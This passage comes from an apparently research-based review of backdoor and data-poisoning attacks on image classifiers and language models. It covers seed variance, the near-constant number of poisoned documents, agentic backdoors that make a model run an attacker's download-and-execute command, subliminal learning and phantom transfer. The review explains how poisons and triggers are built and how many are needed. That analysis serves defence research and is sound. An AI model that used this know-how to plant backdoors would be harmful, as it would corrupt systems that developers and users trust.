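where α is the learning rate. Clean images leave w alone because x is 0. Every marked image raises it, because 1 − p is always positive. If p is 20% and α is 0.1, the weight grows by 0.08. This happens for any initial weights and any data order, and it continues until the model gives the attacker's class on marked images. A deep network offers no such guarantee, but the poisons still all push it towards the same association.

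The 90 successes do not test private randomness, however, because the attacker in this threat model is the outside company that the victim pays to train the network. For some digit pairs, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or the batch size before training converged, which someone who only plants files on the web can't do.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) provides a more direct test. It compares four backdoors on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data poisoned and five training seeds for each backdoor. The attack success rate varied by less than half a percentage point across seeds for BadNets, Blend (which lays a faint second image over the picture) and BppAttack (which reduces the number of colour levels). For WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. This is probably because the warp changes different pixels in every picture, so the network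 has no fixed pattern to learn and some runs only partly learn to link the warp to the target label.

Seeds can also matter when the attacker controls only part of the training. In vertical federated learning, several organisations hold different information about the same people or objects and train a joint model without pooling their data. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) reports attacks that succeed with one seed and fail with another, or succeed at one epoch and fail at the next. A high score may therefore only mean that training happened to stop at a good moment for the attacker.

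The seed may also affect which label a trigger produces, but not whether the trigger works. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021), the attacker supplies a pretrained language model that produces a fixed internal signal for each trigger. The victim adds a classifier with random initial weights, and those weights determine which label the signal produces. The label changed from seed to seed, but in most cases the trigger produced that seed's label nearly 100% of the time. This matters little to an attacker who only wants errors, but an attacker who wants a particular label has to plant several triggers and hope that one of them produces it.

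### Clean-label and hidden triggers

A wrong label makes the link between the mark and the label easy to learn, because only the mark can explain why a picture of a 7 is labelled 1. In a clean-label backdoor, the marked picture labelled 1 does show a 1, so the network can predict the label from the digit alone, and training does less to make it use the mark. The attacker can compensate by adding more poisoned images, or by altering the images so that their ordinary content is harder to recognise. Altering them this way requires a surrogate model to find which changes work, so the attack again depends partly on predicting the victim's model.

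Hidden-trigger attacks leave the trigger out of the training data. The poisons are correctly labelled images with small pixel changes, and the attacker first shows the trigger when the model is in use. The argument from repetition no longer applies, because the victim never trains on an example that contains the trigger. The pixel changes have to move the weights as training on such examples would, and the changes that do this depend on the weights.

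An early hidden-trigger attack worked against fine-tuned models but not against networks trained from scratch. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) succeeded against the latter. It used Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching, but replaced the single target with many images that carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and matched the poisons' gradient to the average gradient over those images.

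Two further steps make the poisons more effective. First, the attacker alters the training images that have the largest gradients, since these move the weights most. Second, the attacker retrains the surrogate on the current poisons several times while making them. Once the poisons begin to work, the victim's weights drift away from those of a surrogate trained on clean data. Retraining keeps the surrogate close to the model that the poisons will produce. An attacker who uses a plain visible trigger can prepare the poisons without training any model.

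### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Language models train on far more data than image classifiers, and researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to poison a certain percentage of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from random initial weights. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

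The backdoor makes the model write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contains ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues placed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random positions in the training data. They trained 72 models, one for each combination of eight model-dataset pairs, three poison counts and three seeds.

To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If each token is picked at random from 50 equally likely options, the text has a perplexity of 50. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

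The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model learned the backdoor even though the poisoned share of its data was more than 20 times smaller than the 600-million-parameter model's.

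The three poison counts are far apart, so the final results alone would not show a moderate difference in the number required, such as one model needing 110 documents and another 240. The training curves are more informative. When Souly and colleagues compared the runs by the number of poisons each had seen so far, the backdoor appeared at a similar point for all model sizes. The match was closest with 500 documents, where the ranges from lowest to highest seed overlapped for all models throughout training.

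Souly and colleagues did 24 training runs with 250 documents and describe all the resulting models as successfully backdoored. If the success rate is the same for every model size, 24 successes in 24 runs put the lower end of its 95% interval at about 86%. Together, the runs are good evidence that the attack does not depend on a lucky seed, though three successful seeds for one model would prove little.

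### The position of the poisons in training

Souly and colleagues also tested whether it matters when the poisons appear in training. They used Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, because its developers published saved copies of it from throughout training. They resumed training from the halfway point with a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German after the trigger.

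Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned sequences in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth). Success depended mainly on the total number of poisons seen. Spacing out the poisoned batches made almost no difference, but putting more poisons in each batch made each one less effective. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. With 1,024 sequences per batch, 1,024 poisons are spread over about ten batches at a density of 10% but only two at 50%. They expect this effect not to matter in real attacks, where a few hundred poisoned documents would rarely share a batch.

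In another test, they inserted fully poisoned batches at three points in Pythia's training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 steps. To isolate the effect of timing, they used the same low learning rate each time, with three seeds per point. Four poisoned batches were enough for a high success rate at each point, although the last model had seen four times as much clean data as the first. With Pythia's original learning rates, about the same number of batches was enough, but the results at 35,000 steps were noisier because the updates were larger.

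Training on clean data after the last poisoned example gradually weakens the backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained several poisoned models for at least 1,700 further steps on clean data, and the backdoor's success rate fell from almost 100%. How fast it fell depended on how the poisoned examples had been arranged, but the researchers tested only three arrangements and found no clear pattern.

A thorough shuffle therefore helps an outside attacker. If the victim places 250 poisoned documents at random, the chance that none of them falls in the last 5% of training is 0.95²⁵⁰, or about three in a million. Without knowing the order, the attacker can be almost certain that poisons will keep appearing until near the end of training. The attacker's risk is that the victim does not shuffle all the data together. Many developers now finish pretraining with a stage of selected high-quality text, and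 a poison planted on the web may not get into that stage.

Position has a larger effect in fine-tuning, which involves far fewer steps. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests, and added examples in which it complies when the request includes a trigger. They compared poisons mixed evenly through the data with poisons placed all at the start or all at the end:

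| Position of the poisons | Constant learning rate | Learning rate that falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed evenly | most effective | most effective |
| All at the end | about as effective with 100 or more poisons | ineffective |
| All at the start | mostly ineffective | mostly ineffective |

The two columns differ in the second row because the last examples barely move the weights when the learning rate falls towards zero. The results for poisons at the start are less clear, because Souly and colleagues also write that 20 poisons were enough at the start but not at the end, which does not fit the last row. They did find that 100,000 further clean examples reduced the success rate to almost zero, however many poisons had come before.

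The order of whole fine-tuning tasks seems to matter less. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor optimised to survive when the victim fine-tunes a poisoned model on several new tasks in turn. Reversing the order of those tasks made no significant difference to its success. A backdoor that was not optimised to persist might be more sensitive to task order.

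### Variation near the threshold

When Souly and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning poisons evenly, their number again mattered far more than the amount of clean data. They fitted an equation to the Llama results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisons. According to this equation, reaching a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisons in a dataset of 1,000 examples and about 34 in one of 100,000. Other formulas would fit the same results, so the equation is only a summary of the range they tested.

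They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch from English to German. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the success rate to pass 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They ran most settings for the two smaller datasets twice, but added a third run for poison counts from about 30 or 40 to 60 because the results varied more there.

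Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured this variation. A LoRA adapter is a small set of weights added to a language model and trained while the original weights stay fixed. Lelle trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs designed to hijack a language model. The poisoned examples taught the adapter to label an injection as harmless when a certain phrase came before it. The clean dataset had 546 examples, and Lelle used three seeds for each number of poisoned examples.

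| Poisoned examples | Average attack success rate | Standard deviation between seeds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 |

A standard deviation from three runs is imprecise, but the pattern is consistent with each seed having its own threshold. Between 15 and 24 poisons, the average success rate rises by about seven percentage points per poison. In this range, a seed that needs three more poisons than another has a success rate about 20 points lower. Once both seeds are well past their thresholds, the three-poison difference has almost no effect.

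Lelle attributes the variation to the choice of examples, since some injections may make better poisons than others. The experiment can't establish this, because one seed controlled the choice of examples, the adapter's initial weights and the data order. The cause matters to an attacker, who chooses the examples but not the initial weights or the data order. Keeping the poisoned dataset fixed and changing only the training seed would separate the effect of the examples from that of the training randomness.

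The threshold also depends on the model. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 58% of the time with five poisons and nearly every time with 15. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 25 poisons, which had worked fully on the first model, produced success rates of 88–97% with two seeds and 30% with the third. An outsider who doesn't know the victim's model or seed can compensate by planting more poisons than the estimated minimum. This is much easier than averaging over surrogates as MetaPoison does, but it works only if the attacker can easily add extra copies and the victim does not remove them.

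### Harder behaviours and later training

Souly and colleagues' main experiment leaves out much of what a real attack would involve. The backdoor makes a model produce gibberish, a simple behaviour that disrupts a service but steals nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not show that 250 documents could make a leading model leak data, and that 13 billion parameters is small for such a model.

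The main experiment also stops after pretraining, whereas developers then fine-tune a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues simulated this step for the language-switching backdoor with examples of German questions with English answers. This reduced the success rate to almost zero on Pythia and below 30% on GPT-3.5-turbo. But these examples train directly against the planted behaviour, which a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor would do only by chance.

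Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tested a more dangerous behaviour through a full training pipeline in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. When the trigger appears, the backdoored model runs a command that downloads and executes a program from the attacker. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. Each model learned from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and then from automatic checks of whether its commands worked.

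The attacker in this threat model does not know the architecture, the training settings, or the format in which the finished agent will receive instructions. Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations are imitation conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Declarations are ordinary-looking documents, such as technical notes, that say the trigger calls for the command. They also compared two triggers: a string of symbols that never occurs in normal text, and a family of file paths that could occur naturally on the target's computers.

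The table shows results for declarations after all three stages, with three seeds per row. The success rate is the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

| Trigger | Parameters | Average | Lowest and highest seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |
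| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |

The seed made a large difference in most rows. In the fifth row, the average and the two extremes imply that the third run was at about 48%, so these are the three models from the example at the start of this section. All three runs gave the attacker a reliable backdoor only in the last row. As in Lelle's experiment, results were similar across seeds when the attack was very weak or very strong and differed most in between. The models trained without poison never produced the command, so the differences come from how well each run learned the backdoor.

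Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on a single use. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. With a single attempt, the average in the last row falls from 92.7% to 50.9%, with a range of 37.2–61.8%. Hu and colleagues justify the 32-attempt measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

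Success also depended on how the attacker wrote the poisons. With the file-path trigger and a 4-billion-parameter model, poisons written as demonstrations succeeded on 3.2% of prompts, compared with 92.7% for declarations. This gap was much larger than the gap between any two seeds in that row. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning overwrites a learned response pattern more easily than apparent knowledge.

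A low success rate before fine-tuning did not mean that the backdoor was absent, because the base models had not yet learned the conversation format of the test. Straight after pretraining, the success rates of the three models in the last row averaged 30.2% and ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, but all three were above 83% after the first fine-tuning stage. Part of the variation between seeds before fine-tuning may come from how each model handled the unfamiliar format.

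These results neither confirm nor refute the near-constant count of poisoned documents, because all three models trained on the same amount of data with the same share of poison. They do suggest that the number required depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants. Hu and colleagues reduced the poison for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. The finished agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, and on only 0.8% when trained with 20 times as many poisoned documents.

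Hu and colleagues attribute this reversal to noise, since they ran the lower poison rates with one seed. They also compared those runs with the best of three seeds at the full rate of 0.1%. That seed reached 20.0%, while another reached only 3.8%. The drop from 20.0% to about 1% therefore reflects both fewer poisons and an unknown amount of luck.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicates two pretraining backdoors by Zhang and colleagues, one that produces gibberish and one that makes the model repeat text from its prompt. To save computing, the replication puts both into a single training run alongside several unrelated experiments. This confirms that the backdoors can work on a newer model, but a single run cannot show how much the results vary between seeds.

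*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse a model predicts clean text when gibberish or French continuations are mixed into its training data. It finds that a model's sensitivity to poison changes with its size and with the progress of training. This does not contradict the near-constant count, which concerns backdoors. A backdoor attacker wants the damage to clean-text prediction to be close to zero, and a model can learn a trigger perfectly while its performance on clean text stays the same.

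## Experiments in which the attacker knows the starting weights

When a victim fine-tunes a public checkpoint (a saved file of model weights), the only randomness hidden from the attacker is the data order, any dropout and the initial weights of new layers. The attacker can use the checkpoint to work out which features the victim's network will compute for an image, or to generate training data that moves those weights in a chosen direction.

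### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced an attack called feature collision for victims who keep the pretrained part of the network frozen. Let f(x) be the features that the frozen part computes for an image x. The attacker picks a target t, say a photograph of a fish, and a base image b from the class the victim should wrongly assign to it, say dogs. The poison is the image x that minimises

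‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The term with f moves the poison's features closer to the target's. The term with β keeps the poison looking like the base image, so a human still labels it a dog.

The victim then trains only a linear layer with weights w on top of the features. The scores of the poison p and the target t differ by w · (f(p) − f(t)), which is at most the length of w times the distance between their features. If w has length 5 and the features are 0.1 apart, the scores differ by at most 0.5, so a victim that gives the poison a dog score of 4 must give the target fish at least 3.5. This bound holds for any w, whichever seed produced it. The attacker only needs the victim to learn the poison's correct label.

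Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a public network, with 1,800 training images of dogs and fish and a single poison. The final layer started from random weights. They targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, and the attack succeeded every time. They trained only once with each poison, so the experiment doesn't show how often any one poison would succeed if the network were retrained. But if the runs count as independent, 1,099 straight successes put the average rate above 99.6%.

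The conditions favoured the attacker because the final layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues note that 100% success is not generally possible on tasks of this kind.

### When the victim retrains the features

Feature collision becomes much harder when the victim also trains the earlier layers, even if those layers start from weights that the attacker knows. Shafahi and colleagues showed this with a small CIFAR-10 network that started from pretrained weights. Before training, one poisoned frog image had almost the same features as a target aeroplane image. Because the poison was correctly labelled as a frog, training changed the early layers until the poison's features again resembled those of other frogs, while the aeroplane's features stayed among those of other aeroplanes. This removed the overlap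 that the attack relies on.

To make the repair harder, Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisons made from different base images and blended the target into each at 30% opacity. The network then had difficulty separating the target from all 50 poisons at once, and the target's features moved into the wrong class along with theirs. The attack succeeded in about 60% of 30 trials with a bird as the target and dogs as the base class. For aeroplane targets, the success rate was 53% when targets were chosen at random and 70% for the 50 that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence.

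These victims still started from weights the attacker knew. Huang and colleagues later found that feature collision never worked against victims that started from random weights.

### Surrounding the target with poisons

An attacker may know that the victim will use a pretrained feature extractor without knowing which one. A poison that collides with the target in one network's feature space usually doesn't in another's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this by using several poisons whose features form the corners of a convex polytope containing the target's features.

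A target inside the polytope is a weighted average of the corners, which are the poisons, so a linear layer gives the target the same weighted average of the poisons' scores. Suppose the target is one half of the first poison, one quarter of the second and one quarter of the third. If their dog scores are 2, 1 and 4, the target's score is 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25. Any linear layer that classifies every poison as a dog must therefore classify the target as a dog too. The attacker builds the polytope on several known extractors at once, hoping that the target will also lie inside it on the victim's extractor.

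A target near the edge of the polytope can fall outside it when the features change slightly. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) therefore moved the centre of the poisons close to the target. The attack was 12 times faster than the best earlier one, and it improved success by 26.75% when the victim fine-tuned the whole network. The polytope allows for some error in the attacker's estimate of the features, but its guarantee still applies only to a linear layer on fixed features.

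### Subliminal learning

Language models offer an attacker another way to use a known checkpoint. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pass on a trait through text that has nothing to do with the trait. A reviewed version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The model that produces the text is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. A typical experiment has five steps:

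1. Give the teacher a trait, for example with a standing instruction to love owls.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. Discard any answer that refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers.
5. Ask this student to name its favourite animal.

*'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that students chose the owl more than 60% of the time after training, up from 12% before. If an attacker publishes the teacher's output, this is a form of data poisoning in which the numbers look harmless and the victim supplies the matching checkpoint.

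*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' finding that the preference passed between models derived from the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found that preferences did not pass between Qwen and OLMo. It tested cats, dogs and tigers in both directions, with 5,000 answers for each combination. The largest increase in how often the student named the animal was from 11.9% to 13.2%, and in four of the six cases the rate fell.

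### Why a shared start should transmit a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) restates its core as a fact about the student's first step. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and δ the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. The student trains on some unrelated inputs, and J is the matrix that records how much each of its outputs on those inputs changes when each weight changes. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by Jδ. A student that minimises the squared difference, with learning rate α, takes the step

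s = α JᵀJδ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

δ · s = α ‖Jδ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly along it unless Jδ is zero. If δ came from one small gradient step that lowered the teacher's loss on some task, then s also lowers the student's loss on that task, even though the student was not trained on it.

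Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the teacher's training changed the two weights by (0.3, 0.1). On an unrelated input (1, −1), the teacher's output is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 higher than the student's. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student's step is 0.5 × 0.2 × (1, −1) = (0.1, −0.1). The second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product of the student's step and the teacher's change is still positive, at 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. An input of (1, −3) would leave the student's weights unchanged, because the teacher's change has no effect on the output for that input.

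If the student's first weight instead starts 0.5 higher than the teacher's did, the student's output on the input (1, −1) is 0.3 too high, and its step is (−0.15, 0.15). The overlap with the teacher's change is −0.045 + 0.015 = −0.03, so the student moves against that change. The step mostly corrects for the gap between the two starting points, which is unrelated to the trait.

The theorem assumes that the student and teacher start from the same weights, that the teacher changes only slightly, and that the student takes a single small step. It does not establish how much of the trait the student acquires, or that later steps will still point in the same direction. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so experiments are needed to test whether the effect persists.

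### Testing the theorem over many steps

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied this with a small MNIST network, using a design by Cloud and colleagues. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits with the ten outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to copy only the three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never receives a digit, a label or the teacher's digit scores (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026). The two sets of outputs are connected only through the earlier layers they share.

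Across 100 seeds, the students classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, where guessing would give 10%. Results ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%. Each seed changed both the shared initial weights and the noise images, so this range doesn't show how uncertain the result would be for an attacker who knew the starting weights.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would improve the copying with the direction that would improve digit recognition. The two directions agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, so they were almost at right angles. To test whether this small agreement caused the student to learn digits, the researchers removed it from every update. Digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. Over enough steps, the weak agreement therefore accounted for most of what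 the student learned about digits. This supports the theorem's mechanism, but the experiment covers only one small network and five epochs, and it doesn't show that the same mechanism dominates in language models.

### Backdoors passed on through numbers

A preference for owls affects all conversations, but a backdoor also requires the student to learn when to show the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. They then used this teacher to generate 90,000 number sequences containing no names or French. A student with the same base model, trained on these sequences, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names that the teacher had trained on and 20.2% of prompts with other female names. It never answered in French when the prompt contained a male name or no name.

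Besides text, this student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at every position, which ordinary web pages don't contain. Whether a skill transfers can depend on these probabilities. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. The predictions of a student that learned from the probabilities explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, while those of a student that learned from the teacher's text alone explained none. Text was enough for the simpler skill of counting letters, where training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

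Backdoors don't always pass from teacher to student. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the teachers learned to give a fixed refusal sentence when a trigger appeared, but none of the students reproduced it exactly. The signal was strongest when the teacher answered ordinary instructions and weakest when it wrote numbers. Reproducing an exact sentence is a stricter test than switching to French, so the two results are compatible. Together they show that backdoors can transfer, but they give an attacker little basis for predicting when.

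### Phantom transfer between model families

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) changed the method so that it no longer needs a matching checkpoint. Instead of numbers, the teachers wrote short answers to the prompts in Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. Each teacher had a hidden instruction to write with affection for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers then discarded every answer that mentioned the chosen subject or in which another language model detected any positive feeling towards it. Most of what remained looked like an ordinary dataset for teaching a model to be brief. For example, one answer defined an API as "A software intermediary."

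They measured success by asking each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country. With Google's Gemma-3 as the teacher and a random tenth of the data removed, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Reagan 80% of the time, Catholicism 64%, the United Kingdom 50% and Stalin 33%. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the hidden instruction stayed near zero. The attack also reached models from three other families or generations:

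| Student | Names Reagan | Names Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

The teacher was again Gemma-3, but the newer Gemma model was the least affected by the Reagan data. If the attack depended on the teacher and student having similar weights, it should have worked better on students related to the teacher, but it didn't.

The attack can also plant a backdoor. Gemma-3 rewrote 25,000 prompts while instructed to favour Reagan, then answered them while instructed to favour Catholicism. After training on these and 25,000 clean examples, student models named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. Using Catholicism as the trigger for Reagan worked much less well. Filters, including some designed with full knowledge of the attack, did not reliably prevent phantom transfer.

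The poisoning budget is far larger than in the attacks on pretraining. The main experiments used datasets that consisted entirely of poisoned answers. When Draganov and colleagues added clean examples, success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. For example, 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues had found the opposite for backdoors with a rare trigger. One possible reason is that clean examples without the trigger do not weaken such a backdoor, whereas every clean answer counteracts a general change in attitude. This explanation comes from informal discussion of the result, and no experiment in the paper tests it.

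### Competing explanations

The theorem explains why shared starting weights can help a trait transfer, but not which part of the data carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the signal is mostly in divergence tokens, the rare positions at which teachers with different traits would write different tokens. When they excluded those positions from training, most of the transfer disappeared.

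*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* argues that an instruction to love owls acts much like a steering vector, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers builds a similar vector into the student. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that researchers add to a model's internal signals to shift its behaviour. The account correctly predicts that traits which steering can't produce also fail to pass on. It fits other results less well. Dubiński and colleagues found a vector that matched their student on the random-network task for familiar inputs, but explained only 11% of the variation on unfamiliar ones, compared with the student's 29%. Draganov and colleagues generated answers with steering vectors instead of instructions, and the answers transferred the attitude poorly even when they expressed it openly.

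Two other papers make stronger claims about what the effect requires. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as essentially a random network that turns a bias into an arbitrary shift in its output. Only a student with the same internal structure could recover the bias from that shift, so shared initial weights would be necessary. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to the LoRA adapters used in most of these experiments. It also found that the effect weakens or vanishes when the student's standing instructions differ between training and testing. This is a practical obstacle because the attacker doesn't choose the victim's instructions.

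Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, provide evidence against both requirements. They transferred preferences without adapters, by fine-tuning all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with plain stochastic gradient descent. They also transferred preferences between models with different initial weights. In one test, they replaced every number in the training data with one drawn at random from the teacher's overall number frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. Number frequencies alone can therefore transmit part of a preference, and a student can learn them without a copy of the teacher's weights.

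Draganov and colleagues suggest that phantom transfer works because different models learn similar associations from similar text, such as a link between certain turns of phrase and Britain. The attack worked best with open-ended prompts, which leave the teacher more room for such phrasing. With 5,000 poisons aimed at Catholicism, the success rate exceeded 50% for the most open-ended prompts and stayed below 20% for moderately open-ended ones. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise describes transfer as most consistent within one model, but possible between models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Nobody has identified which features of the text make transfer between models possible.

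### How much the shared weights contribute

In earlier comparisons between model families, the architecture, tokens and training data differed along with the weights. Tang and colleagues separated some of these factors by using families of models that share a design but differ in their initial weights or pretraining data. They found that models published as having different initial weights had started from the same ones, so they trained two new models.

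A run counted as a clear success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows how often runs clearly succeeded when students trained on the teacher's numbers, and the median rise in probability among the successful runs, in percentage points. "Data" means the order of the pretraining data for Pythia and the choice of pretraining data for OLMo.

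| What teacher and student shared | Pythia: clear successes | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: clear successes | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finished model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

The first row corresponds to an attacker who knows which checkpoint the victim will fine-tune. For Pythia, nearly all of the effect depended on the attacker and victim using the same checkpoint. Without any sharing, the median rise was about one fortieth as large, and successes were rarer. For OLMo, using the same checkpoint roughly quadrupled the rise. Sharing only the random weights from the start of pretraining helped the attacker much less than sharing the finished model, and for OLMo it helped no more than sharing the data.

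In the last row's setting, one Pythia student still gained 61 percentage points, even though it shared neither initial weights nor data order with its teacher. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long fine-tuning that also damaged the student's general language ability, which a victim might notice.

The attacker may not need the exact version of the model either. Tang and colleagues paired checkpoints saved at different times in Pythia's pretraining and found that numbers generated by one checkpoint often worked on another, sometimes better than on the checkpoint that generated them. Very early checkpoints were poor students regardless of which checkpoint was the teacher.

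When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities on text they had written themselves, every student in the four conditions acquired some of the preference, and those that shared a model with their teacher had no consistent lead. But this method requires the teacher to score the student's text throughout training, which an outsider who only publishes files cannot do. For that outsider, knowing the checkpoint makes transfer through numbers much more likely, while phantom transfer works without that knowledge if the attacker can supply a large share of the fine-tuning data. The evidence for phantom transfer, Tang and colleagues' comparison, and the French backdoor result all come from 2026 preprints, and Draganov and colleagues had the resources for significance tests only on results pooled across runs.

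## Attacks by someone who supplies the initial weights, the data order or the seed

An attacker who can choose the training randomness may not need to alter the data. Someone who controls the data order decides which clean examples the model trains on at each step, and someone who supplies the initial weights can hide a pattern in them that training leaves in place. An outsider who plants files on the web controls neither the order nor the weights, so the attacker has to be a company that trains models for others, an insider, or someone who has placed malicious code between the disk and the training program.

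### Changing the order of clean data

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack on the software that gathers examples into batches. The attacker leaves every image and label unchanged and controls only the order in which the victim trains on them.

The order matters because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient is w − 1 on batch A and 3(w + 1) on batch B. Training on A and then B moves the weight to −0.23, while B and then A moves it to −0.17. For N batches with losses L₁ to L_N, the weights after one epoch are approximately

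θ₁ − α Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ + α² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Hⱼ∇Lₖ

where α is the learning rate, Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of Lⱼ, and all derivatives are taken at the starting weights θ₁. The first sum is the same in any order. The double sum includes only pairs in which batch k comes before batch j, so it changes with the order. In the example, the first two terms give −0.2, and the last adds −0.03 or +0.03.

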